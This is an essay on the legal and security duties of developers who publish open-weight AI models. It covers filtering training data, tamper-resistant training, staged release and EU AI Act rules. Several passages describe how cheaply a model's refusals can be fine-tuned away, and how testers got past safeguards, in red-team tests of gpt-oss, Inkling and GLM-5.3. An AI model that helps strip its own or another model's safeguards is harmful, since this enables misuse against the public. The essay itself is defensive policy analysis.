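The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with dangerous tasks. They also don't know how the method interacts with the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Dangerous skills that overlap heavily with useful ones may be impossible to separate from them. Anthropic, which helped develop the method, said in July only that it may be promising.

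Two papers from October 2026 extend the idea. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes a way to move hazardous knowledge from a trained model into new, removable parts. This would suit developers who can't afford to retrain from scratch, but it relies on light unlearning to remove what remains. One reason for caution is that *Pristine Models* found that removing unsafe concepts from image generators after training worked less well than separating them during training.

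### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers accept that the model has learned something dangerous and try to make that knowledge hard to recover. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning progresses slowly. This appeals to open developers because they can apply it to a finished model at modest cost.

Training models to resist harmful fine-tuning hasn't worked well so far. The inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best hold out for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many fail within dozens. The methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. The defences probably fail because late training mostly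 suppresses a model's knowledge without removing it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, hoping this would be a better safeguard than leaving them ignorant. It gave no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions.

These late safeguards can still be worth adding. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking made filtered models more resistant to some attacks. But such a safeguard doesn't justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without it.

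### Testing the model an attacker would make

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the most dangerous version of it they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and trained another on 264 puzzles from security competitions to be good at hacking.

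The biology version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one internal test, where it led by one point. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. The hacking training barely helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any simulated network attack without hints, mostly because they managed their time badly or abandoned promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its threshold for high risk, so it concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little danger.

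OpenAI was judging its own product, but its researchers acknowledged the study's weaknesses. They didn't give rival open models the same training, so they underestimated what those models could do and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. On the other hand, their training sets were small, and a real attacker might put back the biology text OpenAI had filtered out. The researchers also warn against relying on marginal risk alone.

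The assumed attacker largely determines what such a test can show. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe this attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results.

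Few developers could afford OpenAI's version of the test, but many more could run a simpler one. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran its usual tests for dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking skills. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. The versions without refusals were no more dangerous than existing open models. Removing refusals is cheap, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 showed, and the developer can reuse tests it already has.

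There is still no standard method for testing altered models. Results depend on the settings and data the tester chooses, and an attacker could alter a model in ways other than fine-tuning, such as merging it with another model. A duty could therefore require a developer to test the model without its refusals and publish how it ran the tests, but not to prove that no alteration could make the model dangerous.

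### Staged release and GLM-5.3

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. It might start with outside testers, then admit vetted defenders, then sell access to the public through its own service, and publish the weights last. Until that final step, it can monitor use, correct the model or decide against publishing the weights. Thinking Machines suggests adding a stage in which customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. This lets the developer see how customers change the model while it can still cut off their access.

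Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company explained that the model had become better than planned at finding security holes and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, reports that vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings and that broader access through Z.ai's service followed. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after what it called two extra weeks of safety evaluation.

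According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a Concordia researcher told reporters that they knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai deserves some credit for the delay, because it had found an unexpected danger and responded while it still controlled the model, as a duty to anticipate requires. It also published unflattering results. Cornelißen reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

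It is less clear what the delay achieved. Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, and Anthropic's testers usually got past the model's safeguards. Two weeks is enough time to run more tests, but not enough for most companies to fix the security holes that a model like this could find.

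GLM-5.3's licence adds little protection. It requires a security review only of organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. A criminal group running the model on rented chips would not need a review.

A staged release protects people only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next. Thinking Machines says its stages need not end with publication, but concedes that it hasn't yet settled what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. Defenders need access to prepare, but each new group with access also creates more chances of misuse.

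The main drawbacks of offering a model through a hosted service before releasing its weights are delay and the expense of running the service. Z.ai and Moonshot already sell access to their models, so they lose relatively little by waiting. A university group without such a service could still send the weights to a few trusted testers under an agreement, although each extra copy makes a leak more likely.

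### Documentation, reports and corrections

Developers usually document a model in a model card, which describes what the model can do, how they tested it and where it fails. Writing one takes little work if the developer has already done the tests. The card helps honest builders guard against known flaws and gives outsiders claims they can check.

Careful testing doesn't guarantee good documentation. Thinking Machines tested Inkling more thoroughly than most open developers report doing. But Willison (2026, *Inkling*) found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and saw almost nothing of interest in its account of the training data.

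A model card can also help attackers find weaknesses. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, suggest leaving details such as unrepaired vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see those details. For an open model, withholding them works best before release, while the developer can still repair the flaw.

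Before release, an open developer can set up a way for people to report flaws they find later. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains how to report a flaw, what the reporter can expect in return and when the company will treat the research as authorised. That last commitment matters because a researcher who fears a lawsuit may keep quiet. Casper and colleagues complain that some major open developers don't consistently offer such protection, and even obstruct good-faith testing with legal or technical barriers. For a small developer, an email address that somebody reads and a short promise not to sue would be enough.

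When a reported flaw turns out to be real, the developer can publish and sign a corrected model under a new version number. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version must then repeat that work on the corrected one, so some will put it off or never do it.

### What is mature enough to demand

Current practice is a poor guide to what developers can do. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. Six mentioned safety-related data curation, sometimes in only a sentence or two. One, gpt-oss, reported tests of a deliberately altered model. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing the model. (Some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them.)

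Under *The T.J. Hooper*, developers can't excuse omitting a practical precaution just because few others take it. Few developers tested altered versions of their models in 2025, but OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both shown that it can be done. Tamper-resistant training was just as rare, but developers have a good excuse for omitting it because nobody has shown that it holds up against independent attackers.

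The table applies this distinction to the precautions.

| Precaution | Main cost | Evidence | Who should have to take it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe format, signature and written record of origin | A little staff time | Reliable for the narrow problems they address | Everyone |
| Documentation, a contact and corrections | Staff time | Useful to people who act on them | Everyone |
| Testing without refusals | Low for a basic test, over $1 million for a thorough one | Practical, but with no standard method | Anyone whose model might do serious harm |
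| Filtering out dangerous biology | Under 1% of training compute and some harmless text | Strong in small models, mixed in gpt-oss | Developers that pretrain highly capable models |
| Staged release | Delay and hosting | Practical, but with little evidence of how much harm it prevents | Developers whose tests reveal a new danger |
| Filtering out cyberattack knowledge | Loss of defensive skill | Unresolved | Nobody yet |
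| Modular training | A more complex training process | Promising in models of up to 5 billion parameters | Nobody yet |
| Tamper-resistant training | Often some loss of general ability | Fails against independent attackers | Nobody yet |
| Watermarks in the weights | Further research | Ordinary changes can erase them | Nobody yet |

The entry for biology is the most debatable. Casper and colleagues still count filtering among their open problems, since nobody knows how well it works across languages or in much larger models. But filtering costs little compared with training a large model, and the harm it might prevent is enormous. Under Hand's formula, even a modest chance that it works would justify the expense, unless it made the model much less useful to biologists. A duty could reasonably require developers to make a serious attempt at filtering and report the results honestly, without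 requiring that it succeed.

The lack of mature precautions doesn't excuse a developer that publishes a dangerous model, because it could have kept the weights private. Keeping them private need not be permanent. Thinking Machines points out that a model too risky to publish today may become safer to publish as defenders repair the weaknesses it could exploit.

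## Whether a developer with fewer resources should owe less

A thorough test of what an attacker could do with an open model can cost more than $1 million. OpenAI can afford one and a university group can't, so it seems fair to ask less of the university. But people often make this argument for open developers in general, even though not all of them are volunteers or academics.

Some of the most popular open models come from very large companies. In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported that developers had shared 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and more than 38,000 of models from Mistral, a French startup. These counts are more than a year old, and they measure how often people modify a model, not how many people use it. Nvidia and OpenAI also publish model weights.

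Some closed developers have very little money, such as three people who train a small model and sell access to it through an app. Lighter security duties for developers with little money would cover these three but not Meta, whereas lighter duties for open developers would do the opposite.

Most small open developers presumably make altered versions of existing models. A student who fine-tunes Qwen to write better Welsh did not train the original and lacks the resources to examine it thoroughly, but she decides whether to publish her version.

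### The case for asking less

Many precautions cost about the same for large and small developers. If testing, paperwork and legal advice came to $150,000 for each release, a company that spent $100 million on training its model would pay 0.15% more, while a university group with a $300,000 grant would spend half of it. If the group gave up, the public would lose a model that may have been no more dangerous than the company's.

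Lawsuits can end a small project, because a developer has to pay for its defence even if it wins. An essay on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, warns that juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible, and that AI companies may find it impossible to get liability insurance. Without it, the richest companies could cover their own losses, but smaller competitors might not be able to.

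Small developers may overestimate this danger, since the limit on claims for purely financial loss generally protects software developers too, as Musser (2025) notes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*. But a developer who doesn't know about the limit, or doesn't trust it, may still decide not to publish.

If legal costs lead a developer to stop publishing, the public can lose far more than the developer does. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), an article on liability for free software, cites an estimate that rewriting the most widely used open-source programs from scratch would cost about $4 billion, but that the total would be $8.8 trillion if every firm that uses them had to replace them for itself. Volunteers who write such programs receive almost none of this value, so even a modest legal cost could outweigh everything they gain from publishing. The same reasoning applies to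 AI models, though the figures do not.

Strict rules can also protect large firms from competition. Regulatory capture occurs when companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. AI Frontiers describes a subtler version that can happen without anyone intending it. Courts and regulators look to existing customs to decide what counts as reasonable care, and closed developers have set most of those customs. Legislators often exempt cheap models, but the article argues that once an open model passes the threshold, its developer suddenly faces uncertain liability with no clear way to comply. The article predicts that everyone will end up renting AI from a handful of companies.

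Apart from user logs and account bans, the complaint that security duties reflect the practices of closed developers is weaker, since open developers have also used safe file formats and tested models with their refusals removed. The article would accept a rule, which it calls relatively straightforward, that the most advanced developers obtain outside evaluations before release and explain their decision to publish. It also concedes that such models may soon cost so much that only a few well-funded firms can build them. It therefore supports open release, but gives little support to lighter duties for developers of the most advanced models who have less money.

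Capture also explains less than it first appears to. AI Frontiers notes that big technology firms protested when the Biden administration required them to report the results of their safety tests, which they would have had little reason to do if such rules mainly helped them. Nobel and colleagues warn that technology giants can also use openness itself to entrench their power. Exempting every open developer would help them do so.

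### The case against

A victim's loss doesn't depend on the budget of whoever caused it. XZ Utils, a free program that compresses data, runs on hundreds of millions of computers, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it alone and unpaid. Choi recounts how a group of strangers using false names worked from 2021 to 2024 to take it over. One of them helped with the project while others pressed Collin to hand over control. In February 2024 the one who had been helping issued a routine update containing a hidden backdoor. Another programmer happened to notice it before it had spread widely. If the plan had worked, the victims would have lost just as much as if Collin had been paid.

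Collin is hard to blame, though, and the threat of a lawsuit might only have made him quit sooner. Sharma (2023), in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons*, puts much of the blame for such weaknesses on companies that build products on free code but don't help maintain it. These companies add to the maintainers' work by failing to take basic precautions when they use the code.

Under negligence law, being short of money does not excuse a defendant's lack of care. A driver who can't afford working brakes, for example, has to stay off the road. Hand's formula does not include the developer's wealth.

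The formula accounts for how many people a model could hurt. Suppose that a $20,000 test would prevent an average loss of 50 cents for each person who uses a model. The developer must run the test only if the model has more than 40,000 users, because only then would it prevent more than $20,000 of harm. This threshold is the same for Meta and for a student. Most small developers have few users, so they would owe less than Meta even without a special rule.

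Deliberate misuse is different, because one attacker may be enough. A model that can break into company networks needs testing even if only a dozen people download it. Few small developers could build such a model from scratch, but they can fine-tune one that somebody else built.

A developer may also be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little money to pay what a court awards. A student with $3,000 can pay almost none of a $2 million judgment. The threat of damages therefore gives her too little reason to guard against the worst accidents, as it does for a company that a disaster would bankrupt. A lawsuit could ruin her without helping her victims much, but an exemption would remove one of the few pressures on her to take care.

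Choi thinks holding such people liable is still worthwhile. He expects the risk of liability to discourage casual amateurs and to make the dedicated maintainers, who do most of the work, more professional. He also points to patent law, where a company can be liable for inducing an infringement only if somebody has actually infringed. By the same logic, a site that hosts a dangerous upload might escape liability if the person who uploaded it owed nobody a duty of care.

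### A privilege that charities lost

Choi's views are unusual. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, the majority opinion is that open-source developers should bear no legal responsibility for their software, though the article argues that this opinion deserves scrutiny. Choi cites a review of legal scholarship that found no article in favor of making them liable.

Choi traces the majority opinion to the doctrine of charitable immunity. Massachusetts adopted the doctrine in 1876, and about forty states had followed by 1938. In 1942 a federal appeals court in Washington attacked it in *Georgetown College v. Hughes*, finding it strange that the law should protect a charitable institution but not a charitable individual who made the same mistake. Most states then abandoned the immunity. Judges had come to care more about compensating victims, and charities could by then buy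 liability insurance fairly cheaply.

A hospital that lost its immunity could buy insurance and keep operating, which is one reason abolishing the immunity caused little hardship. If the warning on The Volokh Conspiracy is right and insurers refuse to cover AI developers, a small nonprofit that publishes a model would be worse off than the hospital was, though that doesn't justify bringing the immunity back.

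The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 limits the liability of people who volunteer for a nonprofit, but not that of the nonprofit itself. A similar rule for AI would protect a student who helps with a university's model and leave the university responsible for it.

A large company that gives a model away has a weak claim to be treated as a charity. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* provides that a manufacturer who gives a product away in the course of business is as liable as if it had sold it. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but the principle fits a company that publishes weights to sell chips or cloud services.

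### Donated food and blood

In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi looks for a better guide in the law on other things people give away. Courts had developed much of modern liability law in cases about bad food, and they made no general exception for free food. After charitable immunity faded, legislators worried that people would stop donating food. California passed a law to protect food donors in 1977, and within about ten years all fifty states had done so.

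None of these state laws protected donors completely. California's did not protect donors who acted wilfully or with gross negligence (especially bad carelessness), and some states kept donors liable for ordinary negligence. In 1996 Congress passed the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act to even out these differences. It protects people who donate "apparently wholesome" food in good faith, and the nonprofits that distribute it, unless they commit gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

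Fear of lawsuits seems to have mattered more than actual lawsuits. A 2006 article that Choi cites found no documented lawsuit against a food donor before or after the Act. Yet Walmart's refusal to donate for fear of liability helped the Act pass Congress. A liability shield can therefore encourage donations while taking very little from victims.

Blood can carry infections that nobody can detect, and in early cases a few courts applied strict liability to it, as they did to bad food. Legislatures responded with laws protecting blood suppliers, which three states had in 1965 and 41 had by 1972. These laws generally ruled out strict liability but let patients sue for negligence. Most courts then judged blood banks by the customs of their own profession, so a bank that did what other banks did was safe from liability.

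By the late 1960s, researchers had developed a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma, but the blood industry did not commonly use it until the early 1980s. Critics argue that the shield laws delayed safer techniques. Some courts later allowed juries to find the whole profession's practice deficient, much as Hand had done with the tugs.

Choi thinks the choice of rule depends on what is scarce. Shops throw away a lot of good food, and safety codes make it fairly easy to tell when food is unfit, so a lenient rule brings in more food donations at little risk. Good blood is scarce, and its quality is harder to check. He thinks free code is more like blood, because there is too much bad code, too few skilled people maintain it, and experts don't agree on how to tell whether it is safe.

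Choi would therefore judge people who donate code by the customs of their profession or, if legislators prefer to follow the food-donation laws, hold them liable only for gross negligence. He says the same principles extend to open-weight models. Only the gross negligence rule would give donors a lighter duty than commercial developers, because he has also argued for judging commercial developers by professional custom.

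### How far a model resembles donated food

A builder who uses a free model that outsiders can hijack gets a benefit along with the risk, as does someone who accepts a free meal. But if an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital, the patients are harmed without having received any benefit from the developer. Shielding the developer from liability for their losses would make the patients bear those losses so that others could have a free model.

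A spoiled batch of food also does limited damage because it makes some people ill and is then gone, whereas people can copy a flawed model for years. A food donor can check the date on a tin or follow a kitchen hygiene code, but there is no equivalent code for deciding whether a model is "apparently wholesome", so Choi doubts that a test of good-faith compliance would work for software.

The supply of models is divided in a way that the food laws did not have to address. Hugging Face has hundreds of thousands of altered models, and losing most of them would do little harm. Well-tested original models are much scarcer. A lenient rule might encourage developers to release a few more of these, but it would also encourage the release of many more untested models.

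The food-donation laws don't support asking less of poorer developers either, because they protect anyone who gives food away, whether Walmart or a village church. A similar law for AI would protect Meta's and Alibaba's open releases unless legislators limited it to developers with no commercial motive, and it would leave out a closed startup with three employees.

A food-style liability shield would still leave much of a basic duty in place, because it would not cover gross negligence. That category includes the worst and most avoidable mistakes, and many obvious security flaws would qualify. A developer who published a file containing malicious code without running a free scanner could hardly claim to have been only slightly careless. The shield would remove liability mainly in close cases, such as a dispute over whether a university should have run a second round of jailbreak tests.

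### What developers on Hugging Face disclose

Writing down a model's known risks costs little, so documentation is a fair test of whether lack of money explains what developers leave out. According to *RiskRAG* (2025), Hugging Face had about 450,000 model cards in July 2024, and only 64,000 of them had a section on risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reports that about 85% of those sections had nothing of substance, including 52,983 where the developer had left the default template unfilled. Only 9,668 cards, or about 2% of the total, had some information about risks. Much of it was as vague as "makes mistakes", and many cards repeated one another, leaving only 2,672 unique ones.

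Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found almost the same share in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025). Of 456,545 usable projects on the site in June 2024, 15.9% documented how the developer had evaluated the model and 2.2% documented its risks.

The template doesn't seem to have helped much. In the catalog's 2022 data, 4,546 cards had a risk section, and only 367 of those lacked real information. By 2024, the number of cards with real information had only slightly more than doubled, while the number without it had grown to 54,448.

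These counts include many experiments that hardly anyone downloads, and none of them goes beyond mid-2024. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,111 cards, found that most models with substantial downloads did have a card. But developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation less often than almost any others, and the section on training most often. A review of 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that developers often mentioned safety evaluation and limitations but rarely described them in depth.

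Limited resources explain some of this. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a small team of volunteers may not be able to test a model comprehensively. They also cite a Hugging Face study in which people found the risk section the longest and hardest part of a model card to write.

But the researchers also found that, among 789 models that had competed on a public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have any documentation of their risks. A high score suggests that the developer was skilled, though not necessarily rich, so inability is a poor explanation for the missing documentation. The researchers suspect that leaderboards lead developers to care about accuracy and neglect everything else.

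Developers might even gain by disclosing more. *What's documented in AI?* reports that adding detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation was moderately linked to higher weekly downloads. *RiskRAG* describes a tool that suggests likely risks based on existing cards and reports of past incidents. Developers who tried it said they usually concentrated on technical details and that the suggestions had made them more aware of risks. These findings favour helping small developers with documentation over excusing them from it.

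### Ways of adjusting for means

The simplest adjustment is to exempt small developers, but legislators then have to decide whether "small" describes the company or the model. An exemption based on company size would often excuse the wrong developers, because a small company can fine-tune a dangerous model and a rich one can publish a harmless one. This kind of exemption is better suited to paperwork than to safety precautions. A two-person team could reasonably skip an annual compliance report, but being small should not allow it to publish an unsafe model.

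R Street's liability shields depend on the model's risk instead. A developer of educational tools, for example, might have broad protection when somebody else misuses them. This deals with AI Frontiers' cliff better than a single threshold does, because protection can shrink gradually as risk rises. It also gives Meta and a student the same protection if their models are equally risky. But a developer may not know which tier its model belongs in until it has tested the model, and a broad shield weakens its reason to test. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring some testing for the shield and by keeping liability for gross negligence, as the food laws do.

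A safe harbour protects anyone who follows a set list of precautions. Its great advantage for a small developer is that it can work out the cost before it starts. R Street proposes a voluntary checklist of tests before release, and a legislature could give this protection to developers who complete it.

Checklists can become a formality. Choi describes how "secure by design" programmes for ordinary software often produce paperwork without much improving the code, and how federal contractors have faced few consequences for false assurances. If a checklist asked only whether a model card had a risk section, many developers would probably leave the section blank, as the 52,983 unfilled templates on Hugging Face suggest. A useful list would ask for things that others can check, such as a file in a safe format, a valid signature and published test results. Someone would also have to keep the list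 up to date, or it would cover only old attacks and give developers no reason to look for new ones.

Choi would add a safe harbour for research. Academics often share code so that others can check their results, and much of it was never meant for practical use. He suggests putting it on separate sites, away from code that people build into products, and admitting only verified researchers where safety matters more. Atkinson, who wants the same standards for open and proprietary models, would also allow a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research. The protection should end if the work becomes something other than research. Choi's example is TinyImages, an image collection that began as an academic project at MIT and became an essential resource for training image-recognition systems. Its creators withdrew it when they discovered troubling flaws. For a model with dangerous abilities,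 only the restriction on access would help, because a "research only" label would achieve nothing.

Shared testing reduces what developers must spend to meet a security standard without lowering the standard. Public Knowledge (2024), a Washington advocacy group, argued that policy should recognise developers' differing resources, and suggested using testing and certification to encourage safety in open models. R Street wants Congress to fund partnerships between government, companies and universities to build tools for checking open models, and to offer tax incentives to startups that do such work.

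Hosting sites could run many of the checks. Choi calls sites such as GitHub "code banks" and would give them duties of their own, including checking identities and scanning for vulnerabilities, because one site can do this more cheaply than thousands of contributors. There is some evidence that contributors would tolerate such requirements. When GitHub began to require a second login step to protect accounts from hijackers, several prominent developers threatened to abandon their projects, but nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 adopted it.

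Testing by others has limits. A public laboratory may have a long queue, and developers may train their models to pass a well-known test. People may also mistake a pass for a guarantee. Someone also has to pay for the testing, and Sharma's criticism suggests that the companies that profit from free work should contribute.

If the money can be found, shared testing would increase small developers' security duties. In the earlier example, a developer had a duty to run a $20,000 test only if its model had more than 40,000 users. If a shared service could run the same test for $500, the duty would apply to any developer with more than 1,000 users.

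## How present law treats open and closed developers

No statute in the European Union, the United States or China requires every developer to look for obvious flaws before releasing a model. Legislators have mostly written rules for narrower groups, such as the makers of the largest models or companies that sell software. Useful points of comparison are whom each rule covers, what it requires, and what changes if the developer publishes the weights or is small.

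### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, which enforces the chapter, normally counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this amount of compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters, so the chapter can apply to startups as well as large companies.

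The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, gives the developers of these models four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it to regulators who ask for it
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

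Open developers are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission adds that they must not monetise the model.

For security, this exemption removes the wrong duties. Open developers don't have to tell builders about a model's limitations, even though doing so helps protect people from a hijacked model. They must still have a copyright policy, which offers no such protection. Builders can't tell from a file of weights which attacks a model is vulnerable to, and most developers on Hugging Face don't describe their models' risks. This weakens the case for the exemption, which is that open models are already transparent.

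Closed developers have few security duties under Article 53 either. They must document their tests, but the article doesn't specify which tests they have to run.

### Models with systemic risk

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the EU because it is as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

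A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. These duties, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, require the developer to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open licence is not enough to exempt a developer from these duties.

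On paper, open and closed developers of the most powerful models have the same duties, including protecting the weights from theft. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, makes this workable for open developers by requiring signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish or delete them. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. Mistral signed the code, but Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused.

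More open developers are likely to lose the exemption as training runs grow. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models could pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite pressure from experts and EU governments. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it will cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. It can also miss a small model with a dangerous specialised capability unless the Commission designates it.

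The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

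### Who answers for a modified copy?

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties under the AI Act only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at fine-tuning that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even above that threshold, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data.

Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. Training a model of 70 billion parameters on another 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the modifier would have to use roughly 26,000 times as much compute before the duties applied.

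This exempts a student who teaches Qwen better Welsh, but it also exempts someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need very little computing. In one experiment it cites, ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise a closed model's safety training. It would be better to judge a modification by its effect on the model's safeguards than by how much computing it takes. Criminals would ignore such a rule, but people who publish altered models under their own names might follow it.

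California's failed SB 1047 would have put more of the responsibility on the original developer. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and required their developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm from the models and from modified copies. A modifier would have become the responsible developer only after spending more than $10 million on at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning. That compute threshold is close to a third of the bill's main one, which nearly matches the Commission's approach. Below the fine-tuning threshold, however, SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for what others did with its model.

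Nobel and colleagues count SB 1047 among proposals that would in practice have ruled out some open releases, and note that nobody proposed anything comparable for ordinary open-source software. Their criticism is fair where the bill required control after release, though the final text required a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled. The requirement to take reasonable care against foreseeable modifications was more defensible, since developers can test for those before publishing a model.

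### Europe's new test of foreseeable misuse

The AI Act's closest equivalent to a common duty of care is a ban on certain sexual images. The European Union added the ban in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

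The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who has not consented. Developers may not put such a system on the EU market if this is its purpose. They may not do so with a general image editor either, if all of the following are true:

- It is reasonably foreseeable that the system will produce such material, and people can make it do so repeatedly.
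- They can do this without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

This closely resembles the test for an obvious flaw. The regulation's introduction suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Under it, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or make it sufficiently less likely.

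The same standard requires different measures from open and closed developers. A company that controls its model through a website might have to track and report misuse. When people get around a safeguard, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable for its system, and the regulation lists open-source release as a factor in what is reasonable. An open developer therefore doesn't have to recall copies it can't reach, but it still has to take precautions before release.

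xAI would have had difficulty defending Grok's image editor under this rule, because users needed only a short prompt. An open image generator that undresses people on request would fail for the same reason, and its developer would have to rely mainly on data cleaning and training.

The rule is harder to apply when a user first has to fine-tune the model. The developer could call that a significant technical modification. But someone else may already have done the fine-tuning and shared the result as a small add-on file that takes minutes to install. The Commission's guidelines could clarify this. A consultation on the draft runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

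The word "system" leaves another gap, because the AI Act treats a model as a component that needs more parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that publishes only weights might argue that it has not put a system on the market, although a host that offers the same model through a website clearly has. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover those that fall under its bans.

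A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026). That is more than twice the maximum fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models.

The July amendments also ease some requirements for smaller companies, mostly paperwork for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Firms with fewer than 250 employees already had some concessions, and the amendments extend several of them to firms with fewer than 750, subject to financial limits. These companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. But whatever their size, they must still respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required".

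### Software security and defective products

Two other EU laws distinguish commercial suppliers from non-commercial ones.

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new ones during a support period. Under the Act's timetable, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The rules don't cover open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise.

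The Act has a lighter regime for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but regulators can't fine it. This regime suits a foundation that maintains the programs people use to run AI models.

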